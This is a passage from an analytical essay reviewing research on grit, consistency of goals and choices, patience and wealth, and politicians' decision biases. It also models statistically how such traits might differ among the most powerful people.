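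Other outcomes show a similar gap. Singal's *The Weak Case for Grit* describes a 2018 study of thousands of people around the world, in which wellbeing had a moderate to strong relationship with perseverance of effort but a weak or even negative one with consistency of interest. *Grittier and More Hopeful About the Future* (2025) followed adolescents for nine months and looked at how they imagined their future selves and planned to become them. Perseverance of effort had standardised coefficients of 0.32 to 0.42, and consistency of interest had 0.08 to 0.13. When the researchers took self-control into account, the coefficients for consistency of interest fell to between 0.00 and 0.03, while those for perseverance stayed above 0.2.

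### Whether the scale leaves out passion

Duckworth's definition of grit includes passion, and some psychologists think the weak results arise because the questionnaire doesn't measure it. In *Why grit requires perseverance and passion to positively predict performance* (2018), Jachimowicz, Wihler and colleagues define passion as a strong feeling towards something a person values, which moves the person to act on it. They argue that consistency of interest is different from passion. For example, an academic may revise manuscripts for years on a topic that matters little to them. Scientific American's *Grit* describes a study in which students' scores for consistency of interest did not correlate with whether their teachers nominated them as passionate.

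Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies with 45,485 participants and estimated the relationship between grit and performance at 0.13. Three coders who did not know the hypothesis then judged whether most participants in each study would have found the task personally important. For example, entrepreneurs founding their own companies probably did, while students in a compulsory science class perhaps didn't. The relationship was about 0.07 stronger in the studies where participants probably cared about the task. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it depends on the coders' guesses about whole groups of people they didn't know.

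They also surveyed 422 employees of a technology company and compared the answers with supervisors' ratings of their performance. Grit was associated with better ratings only among employees who felt as passionate about their work as they wanted to be. The combination of grit and passion explained an extra 2 per cent of the variation in performance. In a further study of 248 students, grades followed a similar pattern, partly because students with both grit and passion became more immersed in their work.

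If Jachimowicz and colleagues are right, persistence helps most when the person cares about the goal. But this wouldn't show that stable goals help, because passion and stability are different. Someone can be passionate about a new cause every year, and a career official can want the same post for thirty years without much feeling. A scale that omitted passion could still measure goal stability well.

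### Grit and careers

Income and rank are closer to power than grades are, but grit has a mixed record of predicting them. In *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, Lechner and colleagues (2019) studied a nationally representative sample of German workers. Those with more grit had higher incomes, more prestigious jobs and greater job satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and social background. But the researchers treated grit as effortful persistence, so their results link hard work to these outcomes without testing whether steady interests matter.

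According to Singal, Zisman and Ganzach (2020) found that intelligence contributed 13 times as much as grit to success in the job market in a representative American sample. Conscientiousness was about twice as useful as grit. These results don't contradict the German findings, because grit can add something to a prediction based on intelligence and still add far less than intelligence does.

The most interesting hint in favour of consistency comes from *The Role of Grit in STEM Faculty Research Success* (2026), a conference paper on 167 scientists and engineers at ten American research institutions. They answered three annual surveys, which the researchers combined with records of publications and citations. Perseverance of effort predicted productivity early on, but the relationship weakened over time, perhaps because effort without support wears people out. Consistency of interest was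 a stable predictor, but the outcome it predicted was based on perceptions rather than publication records. This link may arise because people who consider themselves single-minded also tend to think things are going well. Still, keeping a goal for many years could plausibly bring results later than a burst of effort, and few studies of grit last long enough for researchers to observe this.

The most relevant career data on power come from West Point graduates. *Early predictors of successful military careers among West Point cadets* (Spain, Lin and Young, 2020) covers 5,505 graduates from 13 classes who stayed in the Army long enough to be considered for early promotion to major. Their military grades as cadets were considerably better than cognitive ability or academic grades at predicting early promotion and selection to command a battalion, which gives an officer power over several hundred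 soldiers. The difference was still there 16 years later.

The research on Army officers suggests that persistence might keep people in the competition for command while other qualities determine who wins it, although military grades don't measure grit. All 5,505 officers had already graduated and stayed in the Army, so anyone who had quit was out of the running. Credé's review raises the similar possibility that grit is necessary but not sufficient for high performance. If so, grit would be common among successful people but of little use for choosing between the remaining candidates.

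### Giving up a goal and adjusting it

Grit research mostly treats changing one's goals as a weakness, but psychologists who study goal adjustment have asked when it helps. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of how people respond when a goal becomes difficult. Goal disengagement means letting a goal go. Goal-striving flexibility is a general readiness to change one's goals or efforts to fit one's abilities and circumstances.

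People who disengaged made less progress on their goals (r = −0.13), while people who were more flexible made more (r = 0.16). Both correlations are small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. The difference in direction seems odd at first, because a flexible person must sometimes give up goals.

Asking which goal the person has dropped explains much of the puzzle. If a cellist who keeps failing orchestra auditions stops auditioning, her progress towards an orchestra job ends more or less by definition. But she may then start a quartet and earn a living from music, which was her broader goal all along. Whether researchers record a failure or a success depends on which of these goals they measure. The review cites experiments that varied whether people could attain a goal. People often made more progress towards their overall aims when they gave up narrower goals that they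 couldn't reach.

The studies also measured flexibility as a lasting disposition, but often measured disengagement as a response to one particular goal. Someone can be open to changing course without doing so often, and in the few studies that measured both, flexible people were slightly more persistent than others (r = 0.09).

Failure may cause disengagement, rather than the other way round. A student who is failing chemistry and then drops it was making poor progress before giving up. People gave up more readily after negative feedback about whether a goal suited them (r = 0.45), although this result rests on only three effect sizes. They also gave up more during an "action crisis", when setbacks pile up and a person starts to weigh whether to go on (r = 0.36). The correlation between disengagement and progress was nearly the same (r = −0.12) in the longitudinal and experimental studies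 alone. Reverse causation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the correlation, but many of those studies didn't randomly assign people to give up or carry on.

The same restriction raised the correlation between flexibility and progress to 0.26, based on just nine effect sizes. This would be as strong as the correlation between perseverance of effort and grades, but plausible values range from 0.09 to 0.45.

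The researchers rate the quality of the evidence as low to moderate. Only about 36 per cent of the studies were longitudinal or experimental, and several of the analyses showed signs of publication bias, including the one on disengagement and goal progress. Results also varied greatly between studies, with an I² (the share of the variation between results that chance alone doesn't explain) of about 90 per cent for both of the main correlations. With so much variation, an average of −0.13 could easily combine situations where giving up does serious harm with others where it is the best thing to do.

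Even so, the results count against the view that the most successful people never change their goals. They fit better with the idea that people do well by keeping a broad aim and being willing to change how they pursue it. If Ruth, the councillor, dropped a hopeless campaign for mayor to run for a winnable seat on the regional assembly, she might well gain more power than a rival who ran for mayor every four years and always lost.

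### When a person's goals conflict

People can also fail to pursue a goal because they are pursuing another that conflicts with it. In *Conflict among personal strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) had students rate the conflicts among their own goals. Students spent more time thinking about the goals that conflicted with others, but were less likely to act on them. Those with more conflict also had worse moods and more physical complaints. A meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal (2017) likewise found that people with more goal conflict tended to have more distress and lower wellbeing.

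The finding about thinking and acting is more relevant to power. A deputy minister who wants to replace the prime minister, but also wants to be loyal, might spend years brooding about a challenge and never make one. A colleague with fewer scruples could act at the first opportunity. The colleague's advantage would then come from having goals that fit together, even if both wanted the job equally and for equally long.

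The research on goal conflict is mainly about wellbeing, and doesn't show that people with less conflict gain more power. Cause and effect are also uncertain. Conflict may make people miserable, but miserable people may also be quicker to see their goals as incompatible, and people with little time or money will have goals that compete for it.

Conflict between goals could also make people less consistent over time. According to the goal-adjustment review, competition from other goals can lead people to modify or abandon a goal. A person who dropped a political career to care for a sick parent would look inconsistent on the grit questionnaire, even if they had always put family first.

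### Is the weak result about goals or about the questionnaire?

Consistency of interest might predict success poorly because keeping the same goals doesn't help much, or because the questionnaire measures it badly. The wording is a particular problem, since the effort items are all phrased positively and the interest items all negatively. Jachimowicz, Wihler and colleagues argue in *Reply to Guo et al. and Credé* that the questionnaire splits into two halves because people respond differently to positive and negative statements. They reworded the eight-item short version, which most researchers now use, so that every item was positive, and gave it to 958 people. The two halves then correlated 0.95, compared with 0.90 in an all-negative version answered by 781 people and about 0.60 in the original wording.

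Jachimowicz and colleagues go too far in concluding that the whole questionnaire measures only perseverance, because uniform wording can create its own distortion. Some people agree with almost any flattering statement about themselves, and they would score high on both halves of an all-positive questionnaire whether or not effort and steady interests go together in their lives. The true correlation could lie between 0.60 and 0.95.

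A rough calculation shows how much the wording could matter. Suppose that the interest items really measured perseverance of effort, blurred by reactions to negative wording that have nothing to do with grades. Their correlation with academic performance should then be

0.60 × 0.26 ≈ 0.16.

The actual correlation is 0.10. On these assumptions, the wording would explain more than half of the gap between 0.26 and 0.10. The remaining 0.06 suggests that, among students who reported equal effort, those with steadier interests did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. But a difference this small is weak evidence, because the three correlations come from overlapping but different sets of studies.

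Negative wording also discourages honest answers. Credé doubts that many people will say "I change my interests all the time", even if they know it is true. Others may not know, because judging their own consistency means remembering what they wanted several years ago, and they may remember their old goals as more like their present ones than they were. Still, adults who score higher on the short version have changed careers less often, so the answers have some connection with behavior.

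A more serious fault for studying power is that the interest items are mostly about projects and pursuits lasting months or a year or two, and none covers a person's highest goals over decades. Only one of the four interest items in the short version is directly about replacing one goal with another. The others are about distraction, short-lived obsessions and losing focus on long projects. Ruth has championed a tram line, then a stadium, then lower taxes, and would have to admit that new projects distract her from old ones. Her low score would not reflect the ambition that has connected all of them since she was nineteen. The full questionnaire does have an item about reaching a goal that took years, but it belongs to the effort half. Because that item partly measures past success, it gives the effort half an advantage in predicting later success.

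Grades are also a strange test of whether lasting goals are useful. Schools reward students for doing well in a dozen subjects, so a girl who cares only about beetles may get worse marks than a classmate who has no particular interests but does all the homework. Grades also come every few months, which gives a student little time to benefit from sticking to an aim. Someone who spends twenty years building support within a political party, by contrast, is working toward one main prize. The weak correlation with grades is fair evidence that steady interests don't do much for schoolwork, but it is very little help in predicting who will take over the party. A better test would be to ask young party members what they ultimately want, repeat the question every few years without reminding them of their earlier answers, and see which of them end up in the cabinet.

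## Tests of whether people's choices are consistent

Grit questionnaires only work if people know how consistent they are and are willing to admit it. Economists avoid this problem by giving people a series of choices and checking whether they contradict one another. In a large Dutch study, people who chose more consistently had more wealth than others with similar incomes and education. But scores on these tests are not very reliable, and people who choose consistently in an experiment are no more likely to do so in a supermarket. Elected politicians seem to be about as prone to most decision biases as the citizens they represent.

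### How two choices can contradict each other

Suppose Nadia spends £20 a week on fruit. In the first week, apples cost £1 each and pears cost £2, and she buys 2 apples and 9 pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 8 apples and 4 pears.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples and 9 pears (her choice in week 1) | £20 | £13 |
| 8 apples and 4 pears (her choice in week 2) | £16 | £20 |

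In week 1, Nadia bought the basket with more pears, although she could have bought the one with more apples and had £4 left for extra fruit. Assuming she would rather have more fruit than less, she must have preferred the basket with more pears. But in week 2 she paid £20 for the basket with more apples, when the other cost only £13. No single ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

Nadia might have a good reason for choosing differently, such as having tired of pears after eating nine. The test depends on tastes staying the same, so experimenters usually have people make all their choices in one sitting. This makes contradictions easier to interpret, but the test then provides little evidence about lasting goals.

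The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this reasoning to any number of choices. If a person's choices show that they like A at least as much as B, they must never choose B when A costs less. Choices can also show this indirectly, so someone who picks A when they could afford B, and B when they could afford C, must not pick C when A is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices obey this rule exactly when some stable ranking of the options could have produced them.

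People can want anything and still satisfy the rule. If Nadia spent all her money on pears every week, whatever they cost, she would pass. This makes the test useful for studying goal consistency, because people can pursue strange or harmful goals as consistently as sensible ones.

Most people break the rule at least once in a long series of choices, so economists also score how badly they break it. The usual score is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they imagine shrinking all of a person's budgets by the same percentage until the contradictions disappear. If Nadia's budget had been just under £16, she could not have afforded the basket with more apples in week 1, so her choice that week would no longer show that she preferred the other one. Her score is therefore

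16 / 20 = 0.80.

A score of 1 means that the person's choices contained no contradictions. Economists often interpret the shortfall from 1, which is 20 per cent for Nadia, as the share of their money that a person wastes by choosing inconsistently. The index depends on the worst contradictions, so one large mistake can lower it more than a dozen small ones.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

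Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red account. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted, so putting everything in one account was riskier than splitting the points. The rate for trading blue points for red ones changed from round to round, much like Nadia's fruit prices. Each person was paid for one randomly chosen round, at 25 euro cents a point.

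The average score was 0.88. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and these simulated people averaged 0.66. About 23 per cent of the real participants never contradicted themselves. People with higher incomes and more education scored somewhat higher, and older people scored lower.

Choi and colleagues then compared the wealth of 517 households, using the score of whichever member managed the household's finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation, age and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 per cent more wealth. For a household with roughly the median wealth of €93,000, that is about €17,000. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15 and 19 per cent.

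The link between consistency and wealth hardly changed when the analysis included measures of other possible explanations: higher past earnings, more willingness to take investment risks, and an expectation of living longer, which could lead people to save more. Adding conscientiousness also made little difference, so the test seems to measure something that a personality questionnaire misses. Conscientiousness was associated with about 9 per cent more wealth, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no association.

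The link between consistency and wealth is reasonably convincing, but not very precise. If there were no real link, an association as strong as the 18 per cent figure would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. That analysis left out households with more debts than assets. When the researchers included them by analysing wealth in euros, that probability rose to about 5 in 100.

It's also unclear whether consistency leads to wealth or wealth leads to consistency. Consistent people may make better financial decisions, but managing money may also make people more consistent, and poorer people may have more worries to distract them during the test. People with higher scores were more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law favoured heavily, so some of their extra wealth may come from making good use of a tax break. That skill is probably less useful for winning a leadership position than for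 managing a mortgage.

### What the consistency score measures

Choi and colleagues regard the score as a sign of general decision-making ability, but it might only reflect attention or skill with numbers. Some evidence on this comes from 467 participants who had also taken a test of three trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The number of correct answers correlated only 0.19 with consistency. Controlling for it weakened the link between consistency and wealth somewhat but did not remove it.

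Participants who took longer over their choices were no more consistent (r = −0.08). This is weak evidence against the idea that the score mostly measures effort, because slow participants may have been either thinking hard or distracted. Three trick questions are also a crude test of numeracy. The score probably reflects more than numeracy or attention, but either could account for a good part of it.

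Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, doubt that the score measures a stable characteristic. They split each person's choices in the Dutch data into two halves and scored the halves separately. The agreement between the halves was 0.50 (1 would be perfect), and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.48 in four other published datasets. The full 25-round test is probably more reliable than this, because each half is short. But they also had 148 people share money with a friend in a similar task, and presented that same task in three screen layouts. Agreement between the layouts was only about 0.4. A person's score therefore seems to depend partly on how well they cope with a particular screen.

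Most people score well on these tests, and Nitsch and colleagues found that the low reliability came mainly from participants having similar scores, rather than from each person choosing erratically. Such a test can show that people in general are fairly consistent, but it is poor at distinguishing more consistent people from less consistent ones. Since noise weakens correlations, consistency could matter more for wealth than the 18 per cent figure suggests. But if the two halves of one short test agree only moderately, the score is weak evidence of how a person makes decisions in general.

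People who choose consistently in experiments may not do so in everyday life. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain a task much like the Dutch one, with 22 choices. They also scored the consistency of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over two years, and found no correlation between the two scores. In a separate experiment with 302 customers, people who were consistent in choices about risk also tended to be consistent in choices about food and about sharing money.

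Supermarket purchases are an imperfect test of consistency, because people's reasons for buying change. A family that buys more meat for a festival, when meat happens to be expensive, looks inconsistent but may have known exactly what it wanted. Chen and colleagues found that the season, the time of day and discounts all affected how consistent people's purchases looked. In the experiment, consistency depended more on cognitive ability and on whether people used simple rules. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that nobody is generally consistent, but it does weaken the claim that a half-hour experiment on dividing points measures an ability people use throughout their lives.

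According to Chen and colleagues, other researchers have linked similar scores to education, occupation, income, wealth and the use of expensive loans. Several studies have therefore found correlations like the Dutch one, but this could be because the scores really measure performance on abstract tasks.

### Patience and wealth

Patience is different from consistency. Someone who always takes £50 today over £60 next month is impatient but consistent. Still, patience ought to help people pursue goals that take years to reach.

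In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured the patience of 3,620 Danes, mostly in their late thirties. In each round, participants started with ten blocks of points that they would receive as money in 8 weeks. They could delay any number of blocks until 16 weeks, which made each delayed block worth between 5 and 25 per cent more. Each person's patience score was the average share of blocks they delayed. The researchers linked these scores to Danish records of income, assets and debts, which come largely from banks and employers and so don't depend on people's memories.

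The most patient third of participants ranked about 6 or 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third in every year from 2001 to 2015. The highest patience score was associated with a wealth rank 11.4 percentiles above that of the lowest score, or 8.5 percentiles after controlling for 70 variables, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did, and about half as well as having wealthy parents. But it explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in wealth rank, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1.

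Patient people could be wealthier because wealth makes it easier to wait for money, rather than because patience leads to wealth. Epper and colleagues therefore also used a survey of 2,548 people born in the early 1950s, who had answered a question about patience at ages 18 to 21. Those who had given more patient answers were wealthier some thirty years later. Their later wealth can't have caused their earlier answers, though a privileged childhood might explain both.

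Epper and colleagues also measured two kinds of inconsistency. The first was present bias, which means saving less when the earlier payment is today than when both payments are weeks away. Present-biased people plan to be patient later but change their minds when the time comes. The second was making contradictory choices, such as saving more at a low interest rate than at a high one. Present bias did not reliably predict wealth. People who made contradictory choices ranked 2 percentiles lower in wealth, in line with the Dutch result, but chance could plausibly explain a difference that small.

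In the Danish data, people's preferences predicted their wealth better than the consistency of their choices did. The comparison is slightly biased against consistency, because the measure of contradictions was only a yes or no, and the researchers acknowledge that their task is not ideal for detecting present bias. Still, a patient person may grow rich without being unusually consistent, simply by preferring to have the money later.

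The Dutch and Danish studies provide little evidence about great fortunes. A Dane at the 95th percentile had about 2.4 million kroner, or roughly $370,000, which pays for a comfortable retirement but doesn't buy much influence. Many people also gain power by winning office rather than through wealth.

### Politicians and citizens on the same tasks

Politicians might make more consistent decisions than other people, because they have advisers and decide on policy for a living. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested this by giving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision tasks as ordinary citizens. Each of the main comparisons included between 154 and 382 politicians and between about 1,500 and 4,400 citizens. The numbers below come from the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, except for the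 percentages in the last row, which are calculated from its counts of respondents.

| Task | Politicians | Citizens | How politicians compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% | Worse, if this is a bias |
| Chose the economic plan presented as the status quo | 67% | 64% | About the same |
| Took the risky option when it was framed as a gain, then as a loss | 41%, then 80% | 36%, then 71% | About the same |
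| Amount needed to wait two years instead of taking $10 million sooner | $14.3 million | $14.6 million | About the same |
| Gave consistent answers about waiting | 70% | 50% | Better |

The largest gap was in a task about sunk costs, which are money or effort that can't be recovered. Participants read that a government had lent small businesses $500 million and had got back $50 million or $200 million less than it expected. Officials now wanted another $100 million. Most participants would have agreed, but politicians were more willing than citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep spending on something because of money already lost on it.

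This interpretation is open to doubt. The officials in the scenario also predicted that the extension would recover the shortfall and pay back the new $100 million, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to agree, however much the programme had already lost. If past losses were driving the decision, one might also expect people to be more willing to continue when the loss was larger, but they weren't. Politicians may have agreed more often than citizens because they trust government departments more. Political ideology doesn't seem to explain the gap, since even politicians who were sceptical of government intervention agreed 81 per cent of the time.

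If politicians really are worse at ignoring sunk costs, that would complicate the idea that persistence is a strength. A minister who keeps funding a failing scheme is persisting with a means, and may be harming the goal it was meant to serve. The same minister might score high on grit in a questionnaire about finishing what one starts.

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from the framing task, in which participants chose between a certain and a risky response to a disease outbreak. The researchers described the outcomes as gains to some participants and as losses to others. The outcomes were the same under both descriptions, so someone with settled preferences should choose the same option either way. Among politicians, the share who chose the risky option was 39 percentage points higher when the outcomes were described as losses, compared with 35 points higher among citizens.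 Nobody directly contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one description, but many of the politicians would presumably have chosen differently if they had seen the other.

In the task most like the Dutch test, participants chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum after two years. The larger sum rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million. Someone who would wait for $14 million should also wait for $17 million. Of the 300 politicians in this analysis, 211 gave consistent answers, compared with 1,538 of the 3,083 citizens. This is the best evidence in the study that politicians are more consistent, though Sheffer and colleagues give it little emphasis.

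But the politicians answered on a tablet or laptop during a face-to-face interview, whereas the citizens filled in an online survey, which is easier to click through without reading. Closer attention by the politicians could therefore explain the whole gap. Age and gender are less likely to explain the results overall, since most of the differences and similarities remained when the researchers compared politicians with citizens of similar age and the same gender.

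Politicians can also act against their own ambitions. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen describe a study by Butler and Dynes of American state and local politicians, who tended to discount the opinions of constituents they disagreed with. Those constituents also vote, so dismissing their opinions is odd for a politician who wants to be re-elected. It might still make sense for one who cares more about a policy than about keeping the seat.

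None of these studies tracked what politicians wanted from one year to the next. A member of parliament could be swayed by the wording of a question about a disease and still have spent twenty years trying to become party leader. The studies also compared citizens with legislators in general, most of whom never lead a government. The few who do might be more or less consistent than their colleagues.

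## What modest correlations predict about the most powerful people

Hardly any of the cadets, householders and legislators in these studies had great power, but we can use the results to make predictions about people who do if the same relationship holds at the extreme. If goal consistency and power correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, people with one-in-a-million power should be about 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations more consistent than average. Between 7 and 32 per cent of them should still be less consistent than the average person. Repeated selection over a long career could make the powerful more consistent than this, while lasting luck could make them less so.

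### One person in a million

The calculation assumes that consistency and power are jointly normal. Each follows a bell curve, and a scatter plot of the two would be an oval cloud with the same trend and the same amount of scatter at every level of power. If r is the correlation and z is how many standard deviations a person is above average in power, then

expected consistency = r × z,

and the standard deviation of consistency among people with that much power is √(1 − r²).

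Power doesn't follow a bell curve, since a president may control thousands of times as much as a mayor, but z can stand for a person's rank in power instead. On a bell curve, only one person in a million is more than about 4.75 standard deviations above average, so someone who ranks one in a million in power gets a z of 4.75. About 8,000 people alive today rank at least that high.

If r is 0.2, the expected consistency of someone with that rank is 0.2 × 4.75 = 0.95 standard deviations above the public average. Consistency among people this powerful has a standard deviation of √0.96, or 0.98, so the public average is 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.97 of these smaller standard deviations below theirs. If their consistency follows a bell curve, about 17 per cent of them are less consistent than the average member of the public.

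| Correlation | Expected consistency, in standard deviations above average | Percentile of a typical person this powerful | Share below average | Share more than 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 68th | 32% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 83rd | 17% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 92nd | 7% | 27% |

About 2 per cent of the general public would be more than 2 standard deviations above average in consistency. With a correlation of 0.2, consistency that extreme would be about six times as common among the very powerful, but most of them still wouldn't have it. A typical very powerful person would be the most consistent person in a group of six.

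Conscientiousness correlated 0.28 with leadership, close to the value in the bottom row. Consistency of interest correlated only 0.10 with grades, the value in the top row. The existing evidence therefore suggests that keeping the same goals over many years is associated with a fairly small difference, though grades are a poor substitute for power.

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why an extreme on one scale rarely goes with an equal extreme on another. If wealth depended equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two were unrelated, ten people might be 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, but probably none of so few would also be very conscientious. Lewis estimates that about 500 people would be 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Some of them are likely to be 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and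 their total of 5 would make them richer than a typical member of the most intelligent ten. Similarly, the most powerful people would mostly come from the large number who are fairly consistent and have many other advantages.

Consistency is also a poor predictor of whether any one person will reach this level of power. With a correlation of 0.2, someone 2 standard deviations above average in consistency would have about 4 or 5 chances in a million, compared with about 0.6 in a million for someone of average consistency.

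### Noisy measures

Correcting for measurement error raises the predicted consistency of the most powerful people. Suppose a test of consistent choice has a reliability of 0.5, about what Nitsch and colleagues found for half of the Dutch test, and a measure of power has a reliability of 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.10 then becomes

0.10 / √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16.

The expected consistency of a one-in-a-million person rises from 0.48 to 0.75 standard deviations above average, and the share of such people who are below average falls from 32 to 22 per cent. If they took the same test, they would score only about 0.53 standard deviations above average, because noise moves their scores towards the average. A study of real leaders could therefore underestimate the difference.

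This correction accounts only for random measurement error. Tax records measure income very reliably, but income is not the same as power, and no formula can convert a correlation with one into a correlation with the other. Correcting the 0.28 correlation between conscientiousness and leadership again would also be a mistake, because Judge and colleagues already corrected it.

### If consistency only needs to be good enough

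Suppose that people more than 1 standard deviation below average in consistency, about a sixth of the population, never gain much power, and that above that threshold consistency makes no difference. The powerful would then be a random sample of the other five sixths. Their average consistency would be 0.29 standard deviations above the public's, and 41 per cent of them would be below the public average. These figures would be the same for junior ministers and dictators, so the rule of multiplying r by z would fail.

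There is some evidence of a minimum requirement for other traits. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, concluded from Swedish data that cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height "appear necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. But chief executives' pay also rose almost linearly with these traits, which doesn't fit a pure threshold.

### Ten promotions instead of one

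Rulers usually have to win many contests. If one candidate in four advances from each of ten rounds, about one in a million remains, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Suppose consistency has a correlation of 0.2 with performance in every round, and luck in one round doesn't affect luck in another. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the first round raises the survivors' average consistency by 0.2 × 1.27, or about 0.25 standard deviations. Later rounds add slightly less because the remaining candidates are more alike. After ten rounds, the survivors would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the original average, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them would be below that original average.

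If luck instead lasted for life, the same people would win every round. Ten rounds would then have no more effect than selecting the top one in a million once, and the survivors would be only about 1 standard deviation above average.

Real careers are probably closer to the lower figure. If luck were new in every round, consistency would correlate at about 0.54 with a person's average performance over all ten, and studies of income and leadership have found nothing close to that. An organisation can also have good reason to make luck last. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) modelled an organisation that watches two people compete twice and wants to promote the abler one. Its best policy is to give the winner of the first contest a head start in the second, even when the first result is almost entirely chance. This is partly because the person more likely to be abler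 then has more reason to try hard in the first contest. A lucky start therefore has lasting effects even in a well-run organisation, and those effects presumably last longer when party leaders promote their friends.

Repeated selection also makes the survivors resemble one another. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model of this that the organisation theorist James March built in 1977. After several rounds have removed the weaker candidates, the rest are all good and differ so little that further promotion depends on chance. The careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin largely fitted the model, since their chances of being promoted or fired did not differ between individuals. So even if consistency only weakly predicted which cabinet ministers became prime minister, nearly all ministers could still be more consistent than the public.

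Some qualities may help early in a career and hurt later. A dutiful official may be an obvious choice for deputy but then be too loyal to challenge the boss. If consistency helped in the first five of the ten rounds and did equal harm in the last five, with new luck each time, the survivors' average consistency would rise to about 1.2 standard deviations above the population mean and then fall to about 0.15. The rulers would be only slightly more consistent than ordinary people, although consistency had affected every round. Conversely, Drugov and colleagues note that skills that are valuable in a senior job may barely affect performance before promotion.

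### Lasting luck with long tails

Luck can also change the shape of the relationship at the top. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Half the firms had a skill of 1 and half had 0, and each firm kept the same luck for life. In every round, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. Skill can stand for any lasting quality that improves results, including persistence.

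If luck follows a bell curve, the firms that survive longest are the most likely to be skilled. But Denrell and colleagues also tried a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck, good or bad, is much more common. The share of skilled firms among the survivors then rose at first but later fell back to nearly half, so firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20.

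One example shows why. A firm with a performance of 6 has either a skill of 1 and luck of 5, or a skill of 0 and luck of 6. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, luck of 5 is about 245 times as common as luck of 6, so the firm is almost certainly skilled. In the long-tailed distribution, luck of 5 is only 1.4 times as common as luck of 6.

| Performance | Chance that the firm is skilled, with bell-curve luck | Chance that the firm is skilled, with long-tailed luck |
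|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 72% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 59% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 53% |

The decline didn't occur when Denrell and colleagues drew new luck in every round, even from the long-tailed distribution. So in politics, it matters whether a single enormous piece of luck can bring someone to the top. Inheriting a throne clearly can, and being the only surviving general after a purge perhaps can too. Someone who has to win six elections against different opponents has a stronger case that their success wasn't all luck.

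### When success feeds on itself

In a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu argued that the most successful people may be less skilled than those just below them. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model. Each person has a fixed level of skill, usually near the average, and goes through a long series of trials. The chance of success in each trial depends on skill and on the results of earlier trials. The influence of earlier results varies from one setting to another, and observers see only the total number of successes.

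Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 50 trials are independent in some careers, while in others the first result determines the other 49. Skill is a person's chance of success in an independent trial, and it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Someone with 50 successes almost certainly had the second kind of career, so we have learned only that they won once, and our best estimate of their skill is 0.52. Someone with 35 successes must have had independent trials, so our best estimate of their skill is higher, at 0.64.

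Pop music provides some evidence for this. According to Liu and Tsay, an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts found that when an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked on average between 40th and 45th. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single.

In *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu (2021) note limits to their earlier argument. It requires that success feed on itself more strongly in some settings than in others, and that observers not know which setting they are looking at. If everyone knows that success always snowballs in a particular industry, observers learn nothing about the setting from an extreme result. In their later model, where snowballing is equally strong for everyone, quality dips among the moderately successful and is highest at the very top. If politics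 worked this way, a typical prime minister would be more impressive than some of the cabinet.

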